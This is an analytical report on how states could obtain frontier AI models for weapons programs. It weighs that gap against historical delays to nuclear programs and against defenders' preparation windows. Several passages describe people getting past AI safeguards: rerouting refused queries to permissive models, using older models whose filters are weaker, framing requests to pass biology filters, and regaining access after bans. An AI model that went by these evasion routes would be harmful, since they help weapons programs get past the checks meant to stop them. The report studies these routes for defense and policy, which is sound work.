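A state without the newest closed model can wait until an open one is just as good, or try to get a comparable model some other way. Most weapons programs lose little by waiting, so a faster route is worth only limited money or risk to them. Even so, people working for governments already use some of the faster routes.

### Why waiting is usually cheap

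A state that downloads an open model can use it for as long as it has computers to run it, and can switch for free when a better one comes out. In the meantime, its weapons program can build facilities, train staff and run experiments that barely depend on AI. If no open model has caught up by next year, the state can still try to steal a closed one.

A state would have to pay for data-center equipment to run Moonshot's Kimi K3 in private. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and at one byte each they would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Using a model is cheap after that. A 2024 RAND study of how to protect model weights cited an estimate of less than half a cent of computing for about 750 words.

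Waiting is riskier when a government expects a war. If its leaders see a 10 percent chance each year of an attack that the weapon would deter, a delay of 5.8 months means accepting about a 5 percent chance of that attack. A rival's program can create the same urgency, as when American leaders hurried the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. Officials in a dictatorship may also set a deadline for reasons of prestige or impatience, as Hussein Kamel did in Iraq. Even then, a newer model helps only if AI-assisted work is holding up the program.

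### Building a model at home

China has little need to wait for open models, because its own companies make the strongest ones. A Chinese state program could presumably use these models before the developers published the weights. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, programs in Russia, Iran and North Korea would lose access to new models, but China's would not. China lacks only the capabilities that the best American models have and its own best models, including unreleased ones, do not.

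Secrecy about methods probably won't preserve that difference for long. According to a later RAND report, the techniques behind AI progress are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Chinese laboratories also need advanced chips, which American export controls are meant to deny them.

Russia has no comparable laboratory. KCSI, a British center for the study of intelligence, describes a Russian intelligence operation whose malware relied on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a Chinese open model running on an American company's servers. KCSI takes this as a sign that Russia can't develop an equivalent, but one piece of malware is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The choice of model may be more informative. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has about a ninetieth as many parameters as Kimi K3, so Russian intelligence apparently didn't need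 anything near the frontier for that job.

No Iranian or North Korean model appears near the top of the public comparisons either. For these three states, a domestic model is mostly an adaptation of someone else's open model, so building one doesn't remove the lag.

### Stealing the weights

A state that steals a closed model's weights can run it without refusals or monitoring. It could even get ahead of the best public models by stealing a model the laboratory has not released.

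RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights. The experts helped rate how likely different kinds of attackers were to succeed with each. Eight of these attacks were probably out of reach for criminals, terrorists and disloyal employees but feasible for state operations. RAND then defined five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, Level 4 most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, and Level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

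*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading AI companies at roughly Level 3. Work on Level 5, the highest level, is still at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out its requirements, is a first version and claims only that a system meeting them could "plausibly" stop the strongest attackers. If the companies are at Level 3, a leading cyber power that made stealing their models a priority would have a good chance of succeeding.

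No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights, though some models have leaked. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The leaks involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and neither looks like the work of a government. In February 2026, Google reported that it had not seen state hacking groups attack frontier models directly. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND's experts said that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public, and such intruders often go unnoticed for years.

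Even the most advanced states carry out their most demanding hacking operations infrequently, so stealing a model for a weapons program would have to compete with other targets for the hackers' time. But a stolen model is also useful for espionage, industry and military planning, so a weapons program might benefit from a theft that its government ordered for another reason.

North Korea is much better at hacking than at building AI, so it might try to steal a closed model rather than wait for an open one. RAND cites an estimate that the country spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10 to 20 percent of its military budget. It would still need the hardware to run a stolen model. An open model would also match the stolen one within months, so North Korea would have to steal again to stay ahead.

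### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Companies often use it on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but a competitor can also use it to copy some of the abilities of a model whose weights it can't get.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Particle News reports that Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges and saw no evidence that the Chinese government had directly coordinated the campaigns. In July, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. Kratsios called ordinary distillation legitimate but large-scale covert copying unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

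American companies responded differently. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked Kratsios and called such copying theft that helps hostile militaries and intelligence services. According to Axios, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models were copied from OpenAI's.

Anthropic published larger numbers in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The totals cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the developers by how much they copied.

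| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures come from Anthropic and describe its competitors, though the company says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. Even if the figures are all correct, they don't show how much copying improved the competitors' models. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure this improvement, and that it probably depends on which ability is copied and how skilled the copying laboratory is.

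Distillation may work worst for the abilities that weapons programs most want. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at serious hacking. Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples to learn from. Kimi K3 might instead be weaker at long, difficult tasks, which would produce similar scores. But Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to models it considered less protected.

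If filters work equally well for biology, open models could catch up in general ability while staying further behind in dangerous biology. But Anthropic found some evidence against this in experiments, which suggest that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

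If Chinese developers copy American models through distillation and then publish the results, the estimated lag of four to eight months already reflects any time they saved. Subtracting more time for the same copying would count it twice. Better defenses against distillation might lengthen the lag for every state that depends on open models.

### Access through intermediaries

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, but people there still reach it through resellers and false accounts. The September report describes five biological projects that Anthropic thinks could have supported weapons development. It withholds the names of the countries and institutions and does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

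In the first case, a filter blocked an application for funding to alter the chikungunya virus. The application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but a military institute would carry out the work. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days. If Claude would refuse a question, the platform also sent it to more permissive models from other developers. A state that wants a capable closed model therefore needs only one developer with weak safeguards.

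Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4, which was then about a year old, and Haiku 4.5, because the filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the subject. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. The researcher might have done at least as well with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a free open model that CAISI had recently found to be about as capable overall as GPT-5, which is newer than Sonnet 4.

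The filters did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two researchers in state-supported programs used Claude to work on toxins that could lead to medicines or to weapons. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep novices from making known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds.

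These cases show that scientists at state institutions can use models near the frontier with almost no lag. They are weaker evidence about weapons programs. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company does not conclude that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. The cases also don't show how much the scientists would have lost by using an open model.

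### Secrecy or a better model

Anthropic could describe these projects only because the scientists had sent their work to its servers. One of the toxin researchers asked Claude to keep the substances' identities vague in progress reports, but Anthropic could read that request too. Anthropic observes that researchers who send it their work sometimes disclose secrets that are valuable for defense.

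Using another company's service may not protect a state's data either. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. In one forwarded conversation, someone handling data for an agency associated with Russia's defense ministry included working credentials for a Russian government database. The person apparently thought they were using a Chinese model, but the data went to an American company.

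A state can avoid this problem by running an open model on its own computers. Defenders value this privacy too. After a break-in in July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face analyzed the evidence with the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines so that no sensitive data left the company, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Some state hackers use AI models even though the companies that run them can monitor their use. In January 2025, Google found that Russian groups used its Gemini model less than Iranian, Chinese or North Korean groups did. Google's possible explanation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool*, is that the Russians wanted to avoid monitoring and may have used local models. But in 2026 Anthropic found a group it links to Russian state espionage using AI at every stage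 of its operations, with Claude among its tools. Hackers may accept the risk of being monitored because their victims often discover them anyway, while a hidden weapons laboratory has more to lose from being discovered.

Some users combine closed models with models they run themselves. A Chinese defense researcher ran a private model on an internal network alongside Claude. A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to help build a surveillance system, then ran the finished system on local models, so Anthropic's later ban could not shut it down. A weapons program could likewise keep its sensitive work offline and use closed models for ordinary programming.

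The choice depends on how much time the closed model saves. In the earlier worked example, an eight-month lag delayed the weapon by 5.8 months. If discovery would set the program back by five years, and the government cares only about finishing early, it would accept up to about a 10 percent chance of discovery to use the closed model. It would accept about 5 percent with a four-month lag and about 15 percent with a twelve-month lag.

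A longer lag therefore gives more programs a reason to use closed models, where the company providing the service might notice them. A calculation that counts only delay omits this benefit of keeping open models behind. Strong filters weaken the incentive, because a closed model that refuses the important questions saves a program less time.

### How other routes shorten the wait

One formula can estimate how these routes affect the lag. Suppose a closed model comes out today and an open model will match it after L years. Until then, the state's other routes to a comparable model succeed at a combined rate of λ a year. At λ = 0.5, success takes two years on average, and at λ = 2 it takes six months.

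If the rate is constant, the chance that every route has still failed after t years is e^(−λt). The state stops waiting when a route succeeds or the open model appears, whichever comes first. Its expected wait is the area under that curve from now until the open model's release:

Expected wait = ∫ e^(−λt) dt, taken from 0 to L = (1 − e^(−λL))/λ

For an eight-month lag, L is two-thirds of a year. The table includes λ = 0.95, the baseline for sophisticated adversaries in Commey's model of release policies. That model adds up the rates of the separate routes.

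| Lag | No other route | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.0 months | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 months | 8.0 months | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 9.4 | 7.7 | 5.2 |

Other routes also reduce the benefit of lengthening the lag. If a state has no alternative, lengthening the lag from eight months to twelve makes it wait four months longer. At λ = 2, the same change adds only about 0.8 months to the expected wait, because the state has probably found a model elsewhere by month eight.

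The table shows how long a state waits for a model, which is usually longer than the delay to its weapon. In the worked example, constant lags of 6.8 and 4.4 months would delay the weapon by about 4.9 and 3.1 months, compared with 5.8 months without other routes.

Nobody has measured λ for any state, and a constant rate is a simplification. A state that steals one model has to start again when the next comes out, while a reliable reseller can supply every new model on its release day. The routes can also fail together, for example if all the leading laboratories improve their security at once. A route counts only if the model it provides will do the work the program needs. A heavily filtered service might help with software but not with biology.

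China probably has the highest rate of finding another route, because it has both strong laboratories and a very large hacking force. Russia and Iran might also have a fairly high rate for openly acknowledged programs, because people in both countries already use American models through intermediaries. A covert program that refuses to send its work to foreign companies has fewer options. If such a program in Iran had to rely on theft and Iranian developers, and these succeeded at a rate of 0.2 a year, it would still wait 7.5 of the eight months on average.

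## What months of delay achieved in the past

Governments have bombed reactors, sabotaged machinery, withheld equipment and lifted sanctions to slow other countries' nuclear weapons programs. Some of the delays lasted only months, about as long as the lag between closed and open AI models. Those months seem to have been worth most when the program was close to a weapon and outsiders could see what it was doing. In at least one case, trying to slow the program may have made it more dangerous.

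### The raid on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq that had not yet started operating. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as many as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, thought the raid had only delayed the program, but just long enough that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War came in 1991. After the war, sanctions and inspections kept Iraq from getting one.

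The political scientist Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), doubts there was much to delay. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium, French technicians were always on site, and France could cut off the fuel if Iraq cheated. Israel thought the reactor could make roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The US Congressional Research Service thought one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years, even if Iraq evaded every inspection. Reiter adds that Iraq would probably have had no bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not finished designing one.

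In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led Saddam Hussein to set up a secret weapons program that had not existed before. She calls Iraq's earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized" in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

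Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Hymans puts the cost at only $1 billion, so the spending is uncertain. But he dates Iraq's pursuit of a bomb to 1982, which fits Braut-Hegghammer's account.

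Saddam wanted a bomb before the raid. Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Saddam repeatedly told aides so between 1978 and 1981. The program might have grown without the raid, especially during a war with Iran. But it had lacked a budget and an organization, and it got both soon after the bombing. That timing is good evidence for Braut-Hegghammer's argument, though it doesn't prove it.

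Ten weeks after the raid, a State Department assessment called the setback temporary and suggested that the attack might have increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons (The Independent, 2021). *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, called the setback significant but said Iraq's long-range ambitions had probably not changed.

Braut-Hegghammer judges that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991. The dates in Reiter's article suggest it was further away. Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium) in August 1990, and Jafar expected to have enough material for a bomb in 1993 or 1994. Either way, the Gulf War and the inspections after it stopped the program. If the raid delayed Iraq long enough for that to happen, it was by luck, because nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait nine years later.

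Israel's 2007 strike on Al Kibar, a reactor in Syria built with North Korean help, had a more lasting effect. Ramberg attributes this to Syria's lack of the scientific capacity to rebuild. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests more generally that a state with a small program may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more people with a stake in doing so.

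### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. The journalist David Sanger told Connecticut Public (2012) that one version brought down 1,000 centrifuges. He said the official internal estimate was that the worm had delayed Iran's progress toward a weapon by 18 months to two years.

Most outside experts estimate a much shorter delay. Some cited by ProPublica thought enrichment had recovered quickly, and Ramberg thinks cyberattacks delayed Iran by only months. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) finds the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She judges that the 2009 version was badly timed and not very effective, and that it may even have benefited Iran overall.

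The Cato Institute points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. The worm therefore didn't stop enrichment, but it may still have slowed it. The official estimate is also open to doubt because it came from the governments that ran the operation. A delay of a few months fits the public evidence better than a delay of two years.

Even a short delay may have had some political value. In an article for the Belfer Center, Sanger argues that covert operations repeatedly set Iran's nuclear program back briefly and convinced the country's elite that outsiders had penetrated the program's secrecy. He counts this among the pressures that helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. If he is right, the elite's discovery that the program was no longer secret may have mattered more than the lost months.

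### The strikes of June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined. Over 12 days, they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's measure.

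Officials disagreed at once about how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program. President Trump said they had obliterated it. A US defense intelligence report estimated a setback of only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear program*). The head of the IAEA also suggested a matter of months (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*), while the Israel Atomic Energy Commission thought it was years (NewsNation, *US strikes set Iran’s nuclear program back years*).

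Before the 2025 strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb and build the bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. Sources told Reuters in May 2026 that this estimate had not changed after two months of a new war, according to Mahoning Matters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. The 2025 strikes therefore set Iran back about six months by the American estimate. The Jerusalem Post puts the time to a weapon at one to two years.

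About 18 months have passed since the strikes, which is longer than the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. Iran doesn't necessarily have one, because the estimate counts from when Iran decides to build it and can stay the same for years if Iran never starts. Before the bombing, the IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons program, and Iran denies wanting a weapon.

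It has become harder to tell whether Iran has started. By November 2026, it still hadn't let inspectors return to the bombed sites or explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran blames the attacks for the lack of access and says the United States could use what inspectors learn to choose new targets.

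Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit it on June 13, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Lyman, an expert quoted in Axios' *What to know about Iran's uranium stockpiles* (2026), thinks the attacks may have left the world in more danger than if the IAEA had kept full access.

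The delay could also be longer than the American estimate. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, concluded in May 2026 that the two wars had badly damaged Iran's ability to turn uranium into a working weapon, partly by killing key people. The institute's president, David Albright, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". This fits the history of tacit knowledge in weapons programs. But Ramberg, writing before these wars, found that killing scientists had not materially slowed either Iraq or Iran.

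### Withholding the technology

The best argument against relying on supplier controls comes from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied how twenty countries developed gas centrifuges and concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. Fourteen countries had managed it with very modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp argues that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because states became more capable while the machines stayed the same.

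MIT News reports that existing controls would not have stopped these earlier programs and that a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to detect. Kemp therefore thinks governments may have to focus more on why states want nuclear weapons and less on what they can buy.

A state that can build a centrifuge may still be slow to produce a bomb. Iraq bought centrifuge technology from West Germany and still had only one working machine in 1990. Hymans also found that later nuclear projects took longer, which is some evidence against the idea that the technology had become easy to get, though bad management could explain both Iraq's slow progress and the longer projects. Kemp shows that controls can't keep a determined state from building centrifuges, but he doesn't show that controls cause no delay.

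A supplier's refusal probably delayed Iraq a lot in the 1970s. Iraq first asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter. France refused and supplied Osirak instead. If the congressional estimate was right, France's refusal slowed Iraq's pursuit of plutonium more than the bombing of Osirak did six years later.

Export controls on chemical goods came too late to stop Iraq, their first target, from building chemical weapons. In 1985, after Iraq had used these weapons against Iran, a group of supplier countries began coordinating their export rules through an informal body called the Australia Group. Iraq kept using chemical weapons until 1988. The controls also didn't stop Syria from assembling the large stockpile it declared in 2013. They may have slowed both countries, but it is hard to say by how much, because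 many of the chemicals have ordinary industrial uses and buyers can look for another seller.

### What negotiators paid for ten months

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is the best evidence that months can be worth a great deal. Six world powers agreed to ease sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear work. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and accepted closer inspection. The Obama administration estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one weapon, from two or three months to about a year.

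To gain those nine or ten months, the United States and its partners gave up most of the economic pressure they had built over years. Iran could sell its oil freely again and regained access to tens of billions of dollars in frozen funds. President Obama also accepted a bitter fight in Congress and a public quarrel with Israel.

The extra months were valuable because they gave other governments time to respond. Suppose inspectors need one month to notice that Iran is racing to build a bomb, and governments need four months to agree on a response and carry it out. If Iran's breakout time were two and a half months, they would act two and a half months too late, but if it were a year, they would have seven months to spare. The extra months would be worth very little if Iran could do the work at a secret plant, because nobody would know when to respond.

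The sanctions relief in the deal is an imperfect measure of what the months were worth. Governments had imposed many of the sanctions in order to trade them away, and the deal also secured inspections, which have value of their own. Critics thought the deal conceded too much because some limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. Still, governments with good intelligence and a lot at stake were willing to make large concessions to gain less than a year.

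The deal kept Iran further from a bomb for as long as both sides honored it, but that period ended without a lasting settlement. The United States withdrew after three years, as ThePrint's *60% uranium enrichment* recounts, and Iran then broke the limits. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which the deal would have forbidden.

### What made a delay worth having

| Attempt | Estimated gain in time | How close the program was | What inspectors could see afterwards | What happened next |
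|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak raid, 1981 | None to 15 years | Years from a bomb | Declared sites only | A larger secret program, which a war ended |
| Al Kibar strike, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Years from a bomb | Very little | Syria did not rebuild |
| Stuxnet, around 2010 | Very little to two years | Enriching uranium, but not to weapons grade | Declared enrichment plants | More enrichment, then negotiations |
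| Iran deal, 2015 | Nine or ten months of breakout time | Two or three months from material for a bomb | Enrichment plants and uranium stocks | Limits held until after the US withdrawal |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025 | A few months to years | Three to six months from a bomb | None of the bombed sites | A new war and deadlocked talks |

A month of delay matters more when a weapons program is nearly finished, but it is also harder to achieve. Iraq was so far from a bomb in 1981 that a few months would have changed nothing. Iran was close in 2025, yet 12 days of bombing by two air forces delayed it by only about six months, according to the American estimate. One reason is that the strikes left Iran with its enriched uranium, which had taken years to produce.

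By American estimates, the deal and the strikes gained similar amounts of time, but only the deal let inspectors see how Iran was using it. The Jerusalem Post reports that, in many ways, the strikes of 2025 and 2026 set the program back more than the limits of 2015 to 2018 did. Governments were still better able to respond under the deal, because they would probably have known if Iran had started racing to build a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer warns that an attack can also create a false sense of security, as happened when Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and hid its new program from inspectors.

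A delay also helps only if somebody uses the time. Ramberg observes that a longer interruption gives other events more chance to intervene, but a delay of months gives them little. CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* argued that the 2025 strikes had allowed time for a negotiated solution. Nobody has reached one so far, and the United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026.

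Any delay has to be weighed against the extra effort it provokes. A raid that sets a program back two years but doubles the speed of the remaining work makes the program finish earlier if more than four years of work remained. With ten years of work left, for example, the program would finish in seven years, two lost to the raid and five spent working at double speed. Nobody knows whether this happened in Iraq, but an eighteenfold increase in scientists makes it plausible. A lag in AI models is less likely to have this effect, because withholding a product causes less anger than dropping bombs, but it could encourage a state to build its own models.

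### Where AI is different

The 2015 deal slowed the production of nuclear material, so each month of breakout time added a month to the minimum time needed to build a weapon. A lag between AI models may slow only work that could finish later without delaying the weapon. Valuing eight months of AI lag by what negotiators conceded for ten months of breakout time would therefore be a mistake.

Inspectors could count Iran's centrifuges and weigh its uranium, so governments had a fair idea of how long Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb. They have no similar way to find out which AI model a hidden weapons laboratory is using or how much the lag has delayed its work. A government that acts only on evidence of a race would therefore get little warning from the lag.

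Software is easier to spread than anything these earlier efforts tried to control. Israel could destroy Osirak with 16 bombs, and Syria lacked the skills to replace Al Kibar. A smuggler can sell each centrifuge only once, and a program needs thousands, so even leaky export controls can limit a state to a small plant. A single copy of a model's weights can supply every program that has the computers to run it, so once the weights are public, blocking nine out of ten copies would not keep the model from those programs.

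Controls on AI have better prospects than controls on centrifuges in one respect, because the AI frontier keeps moving. Kemp's argument depends on a technology that stayed the same while more and more states learned to build it. With AI, even when every state has last year's model, a newer one may still be out of reach. Each closed release that open developers have not yet matched renews the lag without bombing or sabotage.

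The lag between closed and open models recurs with each new release, but the resulting delays don't add up as they can with repeated sabotage. Three attacks that each destroy six months of a program's essential work could delay it by 18 months. A constant six-month lag can delay it by at most six months, however many new models come out in the meantime. The limits in the Iran deal similarly kept Iran a fixed distance from a bomb only while they remained in force.

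## What defenders can do before open models catch up

The lag between closed and open models may be useful even if it doesn't delay any weapon, because it gives defenders time to prepare. AISI calls this "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models and attackers can't yet download an equally capable model without safeguards. Its value depends on what defenders can finish in a few months. They can fix many software flaws in that time, but a new vaccine usually takes longer, and an international inspection system takes decades.

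### Adaptation buffers

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the same period an adaptation buffer. The newest models show what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and society has a limited time to strengthen its defenses.

Toner argues that training the best model gets more expensive over time, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. A government that wanted to keep one dangerous ability from spreading would therefore have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. She supports a limited delay, as long as defenders use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already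 urged governments and companies to do more to adapt to AI, as well as trying to limit what it can do.

Toner suggests some defenses that use AI, such as new tools for finding software flaws, and others that don't, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and checks on who buys sensitive biological materials. She also points out that defenders can gain time by predicting dangerous abilities earlier. If testers predict an ability six months before any closed model has it, and open models gain it eight months after that, defenders have 14 months to prepare instead of eight.

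She warns that even this may be too short if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive together. Her argument also concerns terrorists. A state can afford the computers to run a large open model as soon as the weights are released, so it doesn't have to wait for the cost to fall. But it then needs years to produce a weapon, so defenders have more time than the lag alone gives them.

### Seven months of patching software

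Anthropic has tried a preparation window. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organizations, but not the public, access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before others had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these organizations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

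Fixing the flaws proved harder than finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but by late May the maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average presumably leaves out unpatched flaws, so it understates how long patching takes. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Even after a patch is released, users remain exposed until they install it.

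In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organizations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. Anthropic expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

By November, Glasswing had run for seven months, about as long as the measured lag between closed and open models in cyber skills. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 flaws found in open-source software and only 217 fixed, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's own figures and found 629 patches, including fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic's report.

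Anthropic had told maintainers about only 5,087 of the flaws, mainly because people have to check each one first. Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of those, which is still low after seven months, though many of the reports were probably recent. Neither count includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft made to their own software, which outsiders can't measure.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it could trace to Anthropic. This could mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, as VulnCheck suggests, or that defenders fixed the worst flaws in time.

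Better preparation can help defenders fix flaws faster. Businesses that used Claude Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Cornelißen's own project reported only 120 flaws, after carefully checking each one, and maintainers fixed 80 percent of them. In July 2026, the White House also announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to verify reports of flaws and pass them to the right defenders. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how much the clearinghouse speeds up fixes.

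Defenders were still far from finished in October, when a wave of critical flaws became known as Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the strain on emergency responders shows the system working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He also expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

### Vaccines, stockpiles and inspectors

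Defenses against biological weapons take longer. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, and its partners want to be able to produce a safe and effective vaccine within 100 days of a pandemic threat. In 2026 an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Ebola virus, tested that goal.

CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that two vaccine candidates had reached Phase 1 trials, the first stage of testing in people, 100 days after the World Health Organization declared an emergency. On November 30, day 197, there was still no approved vaccine, and researchers began testing whether one of the candidates prevents the disease. By then the Democratic Republic of the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

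The Serum Institute of India made doses for trials within two weeks of receiving the materials. But scientists had already studied related viruses for more than a decade, and they still lost time moving samples and negotiating agreements between countries. So several months may be enough to adapt an existing vaccine technology, but that is too short to do the earlier research as well.

Defenders would know less about a state weapons program than about an outbreak. They might not know which agent the state had chosen until someone used it, so they couldn't design a matching vaccine in advance. Protective equipment and broadly effective drugs avoid this problem. Existing vaccines may help too. CEPI says officials set aside 50,000 doses of Ervebo, a vaccine licensed against another Ebola virus, for health and other frontline workers, although nobody yet knew how well it worked against Bundibugyo.

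Disease detection has taken many years to improve. In the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, about three months passed between the estimated first case and the first report to the World Health Organization. In 2026 the delay was less than two weeks. Three months is a large part of an eight-month window, so earlier investment in detection can matter more than a slightly longer lag.

Governments have not used the buffer well so far. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) reports that investment in pandemic countermeasures was falling and that the 100-day target was still out of reach in many areas.

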